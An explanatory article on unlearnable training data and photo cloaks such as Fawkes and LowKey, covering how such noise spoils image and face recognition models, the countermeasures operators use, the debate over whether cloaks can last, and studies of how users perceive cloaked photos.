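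Both levels of this optimisation problem minimise the same loss, which has no term for poor results on new images. The noise works by giving the model a shortcut. When a model can lower its loss by using the noise, training does little to make it learn what dogs or ships look like.

With a budget of 8/255, the noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on clean CIFAR-10 test images from 94.77 to 19.93 per cent. Random guessing would give 10 per cent. A second version, which adds the same noise pattern to all images of a class, reduced accuracy to 16.42 per cent. The shared pattern is easier to make but also easier for an operator to discover. Even random noise can prevent a model from learning if every image in a class carries the same pattern, although an operator can get around this by ending training early.

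These results assume that the operator has no clean images. When Huang and colleagues protected 80 per cent of the images and left the rest clean, a model trained on all of them reached 86.85 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.30 per cent for one trained on the clean images alone. The protected images added little, as intended, but the clean images were enough to train a working model.

For one person among many, the more relevant question is whether the model learns to recognise that person. Huang and colleagues protected the photos of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575. A network trained to name everyone in the dataset recognised 16 per cent of the clean photos of those 50 and 86 per cent of the others. But face recognition systems usually compare embeddings, and a network can learn good ones from other people's faces. When the researchers used their network in that way, to decide whether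 two photos showed the same person, it still did well on the protected 50. Protecting every face in the dataset brought that test close to guessing, which no individual can arrange. (The photo cloaks Fawkes and LowKey instead shift a photo's embedding under a network that has already been trained.)

### Adversarial examples as poison

Fowl and colleagues replaced the two-level problem with an ordinary evasion attack. They trained a network on clean images, then fixed its weights and computed adversarial examples against it in 250 steps. They kept each image's correct label and trained new networks on the altered images.

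A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 6.25 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photos, compared with 94.56 per cent after normal training. Accuracy was 19.85 per cent with the noise of Huang and colleagues and 90.52 per cent with random noise. All three used a budget of 8/255. Halving the budget weakened the attack, and accuracy rose to 40.14 per cent. A version of the attack that pushed all images of one class towards the same wrong class reduced accuracy from 66.56 to 1.45 per cent on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photos in 1,000 classes.

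An accuracy of 6.25 per cent is worse than guessing, so the network must have learnt something that misleads it. According to Fowl and colleagues, an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a cat adds faint features that networks associate with cats. A new network trained on these images, which are labelled "dog", learns to connect the features with that label. It then classifies a clean photo of a cat as a dog because the photo contains the same features.

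Two experiments support the explanation. In the first, the new networks made the same confusions between classes that the original attack had aimed for. In the second, the researchers relabelled each altered image with the attack's wrong label, so that the altered dog now counted as a cat. Nearly every label in that training set would look wrong to a person, but accuracy on clean photos rose from 6.25 to 75.69 per cent.

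Huang and colleagues had reported, in contrast, that adversarial noise computed separately for each image did not stop a network from learning. The difference may be due to the stronger attack used by Fowl and colleagues, who computed their noise in 250 steps instead of 20 and accounted for the random cropping and flipping of images during training.

The result is compatible with adversarial training, which uses correctly labelled adversarial examples to strengthen a model, because the perturbations are made differently. Adversarial training computes new ones throughout, against the model's current weights, so the model can't rely on any of them and has to tolerate small changes in general. Each poisoned image, by contrast, carries one fixed perturbation that the network can learn.

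A perturbation's form therefore doesn't reveal whether it is used for evasion or poisoning. One of these altered dog images is an evasion attack if someone shows it to the network it was computed against, which classifies it as a cat. The same image is poison if someone adds it to a training set labelled "dog", but moderately useful training data if it is labelled "cat". Someone who measured the image's noise could not tell these uses apart without also knowing where the image would go and with what label.

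Huang and colleagues found that such noise can also work as a backdoor trigger. They computed one adversarial pattern for each class and added it to 20 per cent of the training images. Adding a class's pattern to a new image then made the model return that class more than 75 per cent of the time.

An unaltered image can act like an adversarial example when a network has been trained on poisoned data. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned images, and it classified 99.99 per cent of them correctly but only 6.16 per cent of the clean originals, which differ by no more than 8 brightness steps. Removing the noise caused this network to make errors, as adding noise does with an ordinary network.

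### What weakens unlearnable data

Operators routinely use augmentation, which varies the training images so that a model doesn't rely on accidental details. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on fully protected data. Lower accuracy means better protection, and the last column is for adversarial examples aimed at a chosen class.

| Augmentation | Error-minimising noise, one per image | Error-minimising noise, one per class | Adversarial examples |
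|---|---|---|---|
| Only the standard kind | 19.93% | 16.42% | 7.25% |
| Cutout (blanks out a square) | 19.30% | 14.62% | 8.11% |
| CutMix (pastes in part of another image) | 22.40% | 16.19% | 10.09% |
| Mixup (blends two images and their labels) | 58.51% | 17.63% | 15.86% |

Mixup clearly weakens the noise that differs from image to image. The other protections remain effective, and none of these augmentations brings accuracy near the 94 or 95 per cent reached with normal training.

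Adversarial training weakens the protection much more. It raised accuracy to about 85 per cent on the data of Huang and colleagues, and to 83.01 per cent on that of Fowl and colleagues. If the protector moved each pixel value by at most ε, the clean image lies within ε of the protected one. A model that gives the right answer everywhere within ε of the protected image is therefore right about the clean image too. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds that error-minimising noise keeps the loss low only at the protected image. Slight further changes raise the loss again, which gives the model something to learn.

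That paper proposes noise that keeps the loss low even after an adversary has made such changes, which adds a third level to the optimisation. A protector could also use noise beyond the range that the operator trains for. Huang and colleagues tried noise of 24/255 against adversarial training at 8/255, but accuracy fell only to 79 per cent, and noise of that size is much easier to see.

Adversarial training takes more computing time and lowers accuracy. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, whose accuracy on clean ImageNet data falls from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent with adversarial training. An operator with other sources of photos might prefer to leave out the protected ones, which may be all the protector wanted.

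A small share of clean images can also undo the protection. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) took a network trained on error-minimising noise and trained it further on 5 to 10 per cent of the clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 80, which is surprising because they allowed only very small changes to the weights. The accuracy itself is unremarkable, since Fowl and colleagues reached 82.30 per cent by training on a clean tenth of the images alone.

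Research on provably unlearnable examples, presented at a security conference in February 2025, offers a guarantee instead of a test on a few networks. Its certificate gives an upper limit, valid with high probability, on the accuracy that a network can reach on clean data if its weights are close to those of the protector's own surrogate, with random variation added. The researchers also designed noise that lowers this limit. Compared with earlier methods, the noise reduced the certified limit by up to 18.9 per cent on ImageNet, and measured accuracy by up to 54.4 per cent on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

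The word "provably" applies only inside that region. Wang and colleagues distinguish the operators their certificate covers from a larger group that includes almost all operators in practice. An operator can leave the certified region unintentionally, for example by choosing a different network design.

### Starting from a trained network

Most of the tests so far began with random weights, but operators commonly take a network already trained on a large general dataset and adjust it to their task. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that most unlearnable data fails to protect against such pretrained networks. A pretrained network can already recognise fur, wheels and wings, so it can connect these with the labels and relies less on the noise. When the researchers replaced its layers one by one with random ones, the protection gradually returned.

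*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports that pretrained weights weakened the protection from every method it tested. Error-minimising noise kept accuracy down to 18.47 per cent when training began from scratch, but accuracy rose with pretrained weights, especially when the operator froze the early layers. These layers respond to fine patterns, so freezing them may prevent the network from adapting to the noise.

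Li and colleagues propose a method called BAIT to counter this. It gives each class i its own noise, δⁱ, and solves

minimise over δ: the average of L(f(xⁱ + δʲ; θ), yʲ), for a class j other than i

where θ minimises the average of L(f(xⁱ + δⁱ; θ), yⁱ)

The lower line trains a pretrained surrogate on protected images with their correct labels. The upper line then adds the noise for one class to images of another and adjusts it until the surrogate predicts the noise's class. For instance, the noise for dogs has to make the surrogate classify a ship as a dog. A pattern strong enough to override a clearly visible ship can also compete with what a network has already learned about dogs. When the protector adds it to real dog photos, the operator's network learns the pattern instead of what dogs look like.

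To solve this, BAIT trains a copy of the surrogate for several steps, tests the noise on it and then updates the noise. It starts with the wrong class to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability, then uses random wrong classes and finally the least probable one. Li and colleagues say that earlier methods described as two-level, including the one by Huang and colleagues, only minimise the same loss twice. BAIT has two different objectives, but the upper one is still a substitute for the poisoner's real aim, a high loss on clean images.

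The next table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on protected data. "Robust noise" refers to the noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples*.

| Network | No protection | Error-minimising noise | Robust noise | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.1% | 61.8% | 74.5% | 14.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 57.5% | 85.1% | 14.8% |
| VGG-11 | 88.4% | 80.9% | 63.3% | 22.1% |
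| DenseNet-121 | 87.2% | 63.3% | 61.1% | 20.3% |

Robust noise protected the two ResNets less well than plain noise, so noise that resists adversarial training doesn't necessarily resist pretraining. On CIFAR-100, error-minimising noise barely reduced ResNet-18's accuracy, from 55.73 to 55.53 per cent. BAIT reduced it to 20.77 per cent with the same budget of 8/255.

These improvements are large, but the method's designers reported them, and the operators in the table adjust their networks in the ordinary way, using only protected data.

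## Photo cloaks against face recognition

A photo cloak is a perturbation that someone adds to a portrait before posting it, so that anyone who collects the portrait gets a misleading embedding of that person's face. It targets the embedding because one person's photos are too small a share of the training data to spoil the network behind a face recogniser. The best-known tools are Fawkes, which a University of Chicago group released in July 2020, and LowKey, which followed in January 2021. Both are meant to make a recogniser fail later on unaltered photos of the person, such as frames from a street camera.

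### How Fawkes works

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) is meant to counter companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than 3 billion photos from the web. The protector, say Alice, runs the program on her own computer. The program needs a face recognition network f, which doesn't have to be the operator's.

The program first picks a target, a person whose face is very unlike Alice's. It takes several candidates from a public collection of labelled faces and averages the embeddings of each candidate's photos. It then measures the distance from each average to the closest of Alice's photos and picks the candidate for whom this distance is largest.

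The program then pairs each of Alice's photos, x, with a random photo of the target, x_T, and looks for a cloak δ that solves

minimise over δ: ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_T)‖₂ + λ · max(D(x, x + δ) − ρ, 0)

The first term is the distance between the cloaked photo's embedding and the target's. In the second term, D is the structural dissimilarity index (DSSIM), which is 0 for identical images, and the budget ρ is 0.007. With the usual definition of DSSIM, (1 − SSIM)/2, this budget corresponds to an SSIM of 0.986. The second term is zero while the cloak stays within the budget, and a large λ heavily penalizes any excess. The search takes 1,000 steps per photo. Every photo gets a different cloak, which makes it harder for an operator to find a common pattern and remove it.

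Shan and colleagues want the embeddings of Alice's cloaked photos to be far from the true ones. The target gives the search a direction, but Alice doesn't need to resemble that target in particular. Using a target also keeps the cloaked embeddings within the normal range for faces, where an operator looking for outliers is less likely to notice them.

Alice posts the cloaked photos, and the operator collects them under her name. Suppose an embedding is a single number. Alice's uncloaked photos lie near 0, Bob's are at 4, and the target's are at 10. The cloak moves Alice's posted photos to 9. When a street camera later photographs Alice and the embedding is 0.5, the nearest stored face is Bob's, 3.5 away, while the photos stored under Alice's name are 8.5 away. The system names Bob or, if its distance threshold is below 3.5, reports no match. The target doesn't have to be in the system.

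The example also shows why Fawkes works better when the system knows more people. If the only other person stored were at 20, the real Alice would still be closest to her own cloaked photos. Shan and colleagues measured the protection rate, which is the share of a person's unaltered photos that the system fails to recognise. It rose from 68 per cent when the system knew 2 people to more than 99 per cent when it knew more than 6. Misidentifying Alice as Bob can harm Bob if the police then come looking for him.

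### What Shan and colleagues measured

Fawkes gave complete protection when the protector and the operator used the same network. Cloaks computed on one ordinary network worked less well on another, so Shan and colleagues first trained the protector's network adversarially. A perturbation that fools a network trained this way tends to fool others too. With the new cloaks, protection was between 95 and 100 per cent for every combination of networks they tried, and 100 per cent when the operator trained a network from scratch.

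They also tested three commercial services by uploading 50 cloaked photos of one co-author and then submitting 32 unaltered ones. Ordinary cloaks gave 100 per cent protection against Microsoft's Azure Face, 34 per cent against Amazon's Rekognition and none against the Chinese service Face++. Robust cloaks gave 100 per cent protection against all three, though the test covered only one person's face.

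Simple countermeasures did little to reduce Alice's protection. Blurring the photos left it above 98 per cent, while lowering the operator's accuracy for other people by up to 18 per cent. A network with much more adversarial training than the protector's reduced protection to 64 per cent. Shan and colleagues reply that the protector can raise the budget above 0.01, which restored protection to 100 per cent, though this helps only with photos Alice hasn't posted yet.

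### How LowKey differs

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, criticised Fawkes for assuming that operators train a classifier on each person's photos. Large systems mostly use a finished network and compare embeddings, as described earlier. LowKey therefore targets the reference photos directly, by solving

maximise over x′: (1/2n) Σᵢ [‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖²] − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

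Here x is the original photo, x′ is the altered one, and fᵢ is one of n = 4 face recognition networks. A finds, crops and aligns the face, so the search takes these steps into account. G is a slight blur. The two squared distances measure how far the altered photo's embedding is from the original's, without and with the blur. Including the blur produces smoother changes that still work if the operator blurs the photo.

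LowKey pushes a photo's embedding away from the original, in whatever direction works on all four networks, whereas Fawkes pulls it towards another person's embedding. LowKey subtracts a penalty for visible change, measured by LPIPS, from this distance rather than setting a fixed limit on the change. It can therefore alter one photo more than another if the extra distance outweighs the penalty.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on a much larger scale, using FaceScrub, a collection of more than 100,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They cloaked all the reference photos of 100 of these celebrities and used other, unaltered photos of them as probes. For the Amazon test, they added a million photos of strangers to the reference set. The table shows how often each service recognised the probes.

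| Service and test | Unaltered reference photos | Cloaked with Fawkes | Cloaked with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among the 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The middle row is the important one for police work, where an officer may look through a list of candidates. Fawkes hardly affected it.

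LowKey needs strong changes to a photo to protect it well. When Cherepanova and colleagues raised α, the penalty on visible changes, from 0.05 to 0.08, the share of probes for which Amazon's system placed the right person among the 50 closest matches rose from 2.4 to 17.2 per cent. On full-size photos of ten people, the figure was 32.5 per cent even with the strongest version of LowKey. The researchers acknowledge that people can notice the changes made by both LowKey and Fawkes. Fawkes can leave marks that look like a moustache or lines on the nose, while LowKey changes the skin's texture and adds spots.

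The Fawkes tests found 100 per cent protection against Azure, which is hard to reconcile with the 74.2 per cent recognition here. Wenger (2023), a co-author of the Fawkes paper, reports in *Reclaiming Data Agency in the Age of Ubiquitous Machine Learning* that the LowKey team contacted the Fawkes team about six months after publication, and that new tests confirmed the drop in protection. The Fawkes team deduced that Microsoft had trained its model on images produced by the public Fawkes code. Cloaks computed on a private network that Microsoft had never seen still worked.

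This deduction is plausible, but the cloaks may have transferred badly from the start, and a test on one co-author could easily have missed that. The private network may also have produced better cloaks for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Either way, someone who cloaked their photos in 2020 could not have known that the protection was gone.

### When an unaltered photo gets out

Alice doesn't control every picture of herself. Friends tag her, and an employer puts her portrait on its website. In tests by Shan and colleagues, Fawkes's protection fell below 39 per cent once unaltered photos made up more than 15 per cent of a person's pictures in the operator's training data.

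To counter this, they propose that Alice open a second account under another name, called a Sybil account. She fills it with pictures of somebody else, or of an artificial face, cloaked to bring their embeddings close to those of her real face. The operator then has two names for the same region of embeddings. In the one-number example, a leaked photo of Alice sits at 1 and a photo from the Sybil account, "Zoe", sits at 0.4, so the camera picture at 0.5 is closer to Zoe's photo and matches her name. With this account, protection stayed above 87 per cent as long as fewer than 31 per cent of the operator's photos of Alice were unaltered. That result assumes that Alice knows which network the operator uses. When she had to prepare for four possible networks, protection was above 65 per cent. An officer who checked a list of candidates would presumably still find Alice's name just below Zoe's.

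Cherepanova and colleagues cloaked every reference photo of their protected users, so their results don't show how well LowKey works when an uncloaked photo leaks. With nearest-neighbour matching, one leaked photo may be enough to identify the person. In the example, a stored photo at 1 is closer to the camera picture than Bob is, however many cloaked photos lie at 9. A classifier trained on all the photos has to fit one rule to both the leaked and the cloaked ones, which may be why Fawkes still worked despite a few leaks in the tests by Shan and colleagues.

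The number of stored photos matters for the same reason. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* notes that current systems store several photos of each person to make recognition more reliable when the pictures vary. Cherepanova and colleagues found that keeping only 5 full-size reference photos per person instead of about 17 reduced Amazon's recognition rate from 32.5 to 11 per cent. They suggest that users change their profile pictures less often.

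### Poisoning or evasion?

Cloaks are hard to classify as either poisoning or evasion, because the operator can use the same file to train a model or as input to a trained one.

| Role of the cloaked photo | What the operator does with it | What the system misreads | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photo | Adjusts the weights of a network or classifier | Later photos, which may be unaltered | Data poisoning |
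| Reference photo, with a frozen network | Stores its embedding under a name | Later photos, which may be unaltered | Disputed |
| Probe | Looks for the nearest stored embedding | The cloaked photo itself | Evasion |

If the operator trains a classifier on Alice's cloaked photos, the cloaking is data poisoning, because the classifier learns from altered data and later makes errors. This is true even if the network underneath is frozen, since the classifier on top of it still has weights to learn.

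Cloaking the probe, the photo submitted for a search, is just as clearly evasion. Suppose Alice uses a cloaked portrait on an anonymous dating profile, and a stranger runs it through a face search engine that already holds her passport photo. The engine finished training long before the search, and the cloak causes it to misidentify her.

A cloak on the probe photo may fail if the reference photos are cloaked too. Fawkes moves all of Alice's photos to the same region, so a cloaked probe at 9 would match the cloaked references at 9, and the search engine would correctly name her. Fawkes works when only one side of the comparison is cloaked. LowKey has no common target, so its cloaked photos may not end up together, but its objective doesn't keep them apart either.

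Most large systems use a frozen network with a reference set, and it is disputed whether cloaking photos against them is evasion or poisoning. There is a good argument for calling it evasion. The cloaked photo is an input to a finished network, which gives it the wrong embedding, and the protector computes the cloak exactly as an attacker computes an adversarial example. The photo doesn't change the network's weights, so if the operator deletes the photo, the network works as well as before.

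But the network is only one part of the recogniser. The complete system names a probe by comparing its embedding with the stored ones. Nearest-neighbour matching has no training stage apart from storing labelled examples, so these examples are the data it learns from. Once Alice's cloaked photo is stored among them, it causes errors on later pictures that nobody has altered, whereas in evasion the altered input is the one misread. For the recogniser as a whole, this is therefore data poisoning, carried out with an adversarial example against the network. Anyone who means only the network can reasonably call the same act evasion, but they should say so.

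Researchers have classed photo cloaking as both data poisoning and evasion. Shan and colleagues call it "a form of data poisoning" and contrast it with wearing patterned glasses, which they class as evasion. They say they did not design it for systems that only compare similarity, such as Amazon's, but expected it to work there. Cherepanova and colleagues call LowKey an "evasion tool" and Fawkes the "data poisoning alternative", although they applied both tools to the same reference photos in the same test.

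Wenger's thesis is more precise because it distinguishes the three roles. It places Fawkes and LowKey in the reference stage, assumes that the network is already well trained, and describes the tools as poisoning feature vectors (embeddings) before the system stores them. It uses "evade" only for probes. *Oriole* (2021), an early critique, describes Fawkes as a protection against unauthorised training.

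According to Cherepanova and colleagues, of the two commercial services in the LowKey test, Microsoft's updates its model on the uploaded photos and Amazon's apparently does not. The same cloaked files were therefore training data at Microsoft but only reference data at Amazon, and the people in the photos could not have known how each company used them.

Because a probe can later become a reference photo, a tool built for evasion could also poison the stored embeddings. Wenger points out that designers of evasion tools have not considered this.

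### The second-mover argument

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue that no cloak can protect people in the long run. They treat both tools as poisoning, though their main experiments use a frozen network and nearest-neighbour matching. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the tools count as poisoning, because its premises are about the order in which the two sides act.

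It starts from the fact, mentioned earlier, that a posted photo is fixed once an operator has copied it.

The operator also chooses its network after seeing the photos, and it can switch networks at any time. It usually has better information than Alice, too. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so the operator can run them on as many photos as it wants, while Alice can't access the operator's system to check whether her cloak works.

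Faces change slowly, so old photos remain useful for face recognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research in which a system that knew a person at 20 could still recognise them at 30. If faces changed quickly, Alice could wait until the old photos were no longer useful for recognising her.

Eventually, some later or specially adapted network will resist the cloak. The operator can then apply that network to Alice's old photos and ignore everything she has posted since. Her cloak therefore has to work against every network the operator might use over many years.

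Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, because an improved cloak can't protect earlier photos. They model this as a game with multiple rounds, in which the defender keeps everything from earlier rounds. In the usual version, the attacker supplies altered data once and the defender trains once.

The first three premises are hard to dispute if the operator keeps the original files. An operator that kept only the embeddings couldn't run them through a new network. The last premise is empirical, and most of the experiments test it.

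### Waiting for a better network

In the main experiments, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked all the training photos of one of FaceScrub's 530 celebrities and measured how often the system failed to recognise that person in unaltered photos. They repeated this with 20 different people. None of the networks in these experiments had been prepared for cloaks.

The original Fawkes, version 0.3, substantially raised the error rate of only one network, the one it had used to compute the cloaks. Version 1.0, from April 2021, raised the error rate to 100 per cent on Celeb1M, the network it now targeted, and also worked against several older networks. But it failed against MagFace, a recogniser published in March 2021 that correctly identifies 96.6 per cent of unprotected photos.

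LowKey still worked against MagFace. To defeat LowKey, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. They adapted CLIP in stages.

| Version of CLIP | Accuracy on unprotected faces | Error rate on people using LowKey |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 83% | 29% |
| Blend of the released and face-trained weights | 92% | 16% |

Training CLIP on faces raised its accuracy above 95 per cent but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. Averaging the model's weights from before and after this training, with the new weights counting for 60 per cent, kept much of both the accuracy and the resistance. The averaged model failed to recognise a person using LowKey 16 per cent of the time, about twice the 8 per cent error rate for an unprotected person.

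These results show that cloaks can fail on networks they were not designed for. They are weaker evidence that cloaks fail over time, because MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly in a separate experiment with images of ordinary objects. They computed adversarial examples against four networks that were available in 2015 and tried them on later networks that had no special defence. A network from December 2015 labelled 8 per cent of the altered images correctly, compared with 76 per cent of the originals. For a network from October 2020, the figures were 57 and 83 per cent.

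Updating the cloak didn't help people who had used the old version. When half of a person's photos carried Fawkes 0.3 and the other half 1.0, Celeb1M's error rate was 6 per cent, against 100 per cent with version 1.0 alone. The older cloaks barely moved the embedding on that network, so those photos had much the same effect as uncloaked ones. A single uncloaked photo was also enough to defeat both tools in these tests. Many people had pictures online before July 2020, and an operator could use those.

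### Training against the cloak

An operator can train a network to handle cloaked photos instead of waiting. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the cloaking tools on photos of 265 people, then trained an existing network for 500 steps to give the original and cloaked versions the same name. They tested the network on people whose photos were not used in that training.

Before the extra training, the network failed on 55 to 77 per cent of photos of people who had used a cloak and 8 per cent of photos of other people. Afterwards, it recognised cloak users about as well as anyone else. Such training is easier than general adversarial training because the cloaks can no longer change.

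Adapting the network might make it less accurate on ordinary faces. To avoid this, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran MagFace first and used the robust network only when MagFace found no confident match. Fewer than 2 per cent of unaltered images needed both models, and the combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also trained a detector to tell cloaked photos from unaltered ones. On photos of 20 new people, it found 99.8 per cent of those cloaked with LowKey or with Fawkes's strongest setting, and 99.8 per cent of the photos it flagged were cloaked. An operator could use it to discard cloaked photos and keep unaltered ones of the same person. They also worry that police might take an interest in people who try to hide from face recognition.

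The detector would be less reliable for that purpose than the figures suggest, because half of the test photos were cloaked. If only one photo in a thousand were cloaked, the detector would flag 998 of the 1,000 cloaked photos in a million, but also about 2,000 uncloaked ones. About two out of three flagged photos would therefore be uncloaked. This hardly matters for filtering, since an operator loses little by discarding a few uncloaked photos. A detector also has to be trained on the cloaking tool it is meant to detect. One trained only on LowKey found just 43.9 per cent of photos with the strongest Fawkes cloaks.

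Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested one protected person at a time and used tidy, already cropped portraits, which may have made the operator's task easier. But they counted only the closest match, and a system that returns 50 candidates would probably have found more people.

### Does the argument reach evasion?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that evasion favours the person hiding. The operator has to commit to a network, and a person can then choose glasses or make-up to defeat it before walking past the camera. This is correct when the system processes the picture once, immediately, and the result can't be revised, as when a door opens and lets the wrong person in.

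Many pictures are kept, however. The stranger with Alice's dating photo can save it, try again in three years with a newer search engine, and learn who she is. This is still evasion, because the photo is the probe in both searches, but Alice altered it before the newer engine existed and can't change the saved copy. The same applies to stored video of a person in patterned glasses. The operator's advantage comes from having a permanent record that it can analyze again with a better system, and evasion can leave such a record just as poisoning can.

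The argument applies to cloaks on both probes and reference photos, but it is more damaging to cloaks on reference photos because Alice loses more when they fail. If a later network is unaffected by the cloak on a probe, the operator can identify her in that picture and perhaps learn where she was that day. If it is unaffected by the cloak on a reference photo, the operator gets a working record of her face and can recognise her in every later picture.

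### What delay and cost are worth

Shan and colleagues had already admitted that Fawkes was not future-proof. In reply to the second-mover argument, Wenger accepts that a determined operator can win but questions whether permanent protection is the right standard. Security tools commonly aim to make attacks difficult enough that attackers look for easier victims. Cloaks can also protect people for a while, until laws or better technical methods arrive.

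The argument from cost depends on how many people the cost is spread over. Wenger admits that nobody has measured the cost, but suggests that an extra $25 per person, for example, might change an operator's calculations. However, the adaptive defence needed photos of only 265 people and a short training run, after which it worked on photos of anyone who used the same tools. The cost per person of defeating a cloak therefore falls as more people use it. An operator that upgrades its network for other reasons may also defeat the cloak, and would pay extra only to process the old photos again.

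Cloaks that differed secretly from person to person could prevent the operator from training against all of them at once. Wenger's account of the private network that still worked against Azure gives this idea some support. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the design of such a cloak an open problem, and note that it would still be vulnerable to better future networks.

A cloak that only delays recognition can still help someone hiding from a stalker, who benefits if a face search fails this year even if it would succeed in 2030. Delay helps a protester less if her face is on stored video, because the operator can search the recording again once its software can match her face to her cloaked reference photos.

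Radiya-Dixit and colleagues object that cloaks can make people less private, because a cautious person who would otherwise have kept their photos offline may trust the tool and post them. This is a good objection, but it applies only to such people. Someone who would have posted the photos anyway loses little by cloaking them, apart from the effort, some image quality and the risk that a detector will flag them.

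Ben Zhao, another of Fawkes's designers, was more optimistic. He told UChicago CS, his department's news site, that there might be "short term countermeasures" but that image-modification tools would remain significant in the long run. The evidence suggests instead that a cloak is most likely to work soon after its release. Wenger disagrees with Radiya-Dixit and colleagues less than their dispute suggests, since both sides look to regulation for lasting protection.

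### Fawkes in 2026

Fawkes is still free to download in 2026. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* demonstrates it on Windows 11 and mentions versions for macOS and Linux. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021, but most of them must have been of the version that failed against nearly every network in the tests by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, so its popularity isn't evidence that it works.

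The tests described here date from 2020 and 2021. Fawkes 1.0 failed against MagFace and the adapted CLIP in those tests, and operators have since had about five years to improve their systems. Unless a new test shows otherwise, anyone who cloaks a photo with Fawkes today should assume that an up-to-date recogniser can still identify them.

Even a perfect cloak has no effect on photos it isn't applied to. According to the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, Fawkes has no effect on models built from legitimately obtained images, such as those used by law enforcement. That is true of a system built on driving licence photos, which Wenger says the FBI uses. But a cloak's effect depends on whether the photos were cloaked, not on the operator's legal authority, and police forces have also used Clearview AI, whose reference photos come from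 social media and so could have been cloaked.

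## Why privacy tools aim for changes people cannot see

Designers of photo cloaks usually try to make their changes invisible, even if they don't quite succeed. Fawkes limits the visible change to a photo, and LowKey's objective penalizes visible change. *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces this aim to an intuition that a change nobody can see leaves a photo as useful as before, so people will be willing to post it.

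The full case for invisibility also concerns the operator. It consists of four claims, and some could be true without the others:

- The photo has to stay useful to the friends it is meant for.
- People refuse to post photos with visible damage.
- An operator can't filter out a change that nobody notices.
- An unnoticed change draws no suspicion to the person who made it.

### What friends need from a photo

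Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, argue that friends can recognise someone even when the face in a picture has been altered. They know the person's hair, build and clothes, and can often guess who it is from the caption or the event. People are also better at recognising familiar faces than unfamiliar ones in poor pictures.

Their tool, PerceptFace, takes advantage of this tolerance. It separates the features that identify a face from the rest of the picture, then alters those features to generate a slightly different face. Because viewers are more sensitive to changes in the mouth and eyes, training penalizes these more than changes to the nose or skin. The resulting images had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.826 to the originals, compared with 0.976 for Fawkes.

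Wang and colleagues used photos of ten celebrities to imitate friends' knowledge of each other. Thirty participants looked at sets of nine photos, three of a celebrity and six of other people, and were asked to pick out every photo of the celebrity. PerceptFace had altered one of the three. Participants included the altered photo in 513 of 564 valid answers, or 91 per cent. The task was fairly easy, because two unaltered photos of the same celebrity were in view and most pictures showed the face from the front. Answers that included the altered photo also counted as successes even when they wrongly included other people. Still, the result suggests that an altered photo only needs to keep the person recognisable to friends, which is a much looser requirement than making the change invisible.

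### What people dislike about cloaked photos

In *The Subversive AI Acceptance Scale (SAIA-8)*, Logas, Garg and colleagues (2024) asked 15 people to bring photos they had considered sharing but had not shared for privacy reasons. The participants tried Fawkes, LowKey, a pixelating filter and an emoji that covered the face.

Most of the 15 participants disliked how the two cloaks changed their faces in photos. One said that LowKey "makes me look diseased", and others thought it had aged them. Another had spent about 40 minutes on make-up, partly to avoid any hint of a moustache, and LowKey added one. The only participant who reacted positively was a transgender woman, who found the changes "extremely validating" because they softened her brow and jaw.

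When Fawkes ran on a weak setting and the photo looked unchanged, participants doubted that it did anything. They generally preferred pixelation or the emoji, because they could see how these hid a face. Logas and colleagues conclude that designers should stop aiming for imperceptible changes, because people distrust changes they can't see and dislike the flaws that appear when the attempt fails.

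The participants' doubts about the weak setting were partly justified. In later tests by Lagogiannis and colleagues, the face recognition network ArcFace matched 90.5 per cent of pairs of photos showing the same person. When Fawkes cloaked one photo in each pair, ArcFace matched 85.9 per cent on the weakest setting, 67.1 per cent on the medium one and 56.5 per cent on the strongest. But how visible the changes are is an unreliable guide to how well they protect, and one interviewee warned that people could be misled by what they saw.

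Logas and colleagues turned the interviews into 106 statements and used several surveys to narrow them down to the eight that make up the SAIA-8 scale. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The statements cover, for example, whether the filter makes them look less human, whether it defeats the purpose of sharing the photo and whether they would post the result.

Two of the statements describe visible changes as a drawback of a filter: that the changes are immediately noticeable, and that family or friends would ask about them. Thirty people rated their own photos after applying LowKey or the strongest Fawkes setting. Their average agreement was 4.13 with the first statement and 4.33 with the second, so these users found the changes conspicuous even though the tools were designed to be unobtrusive.

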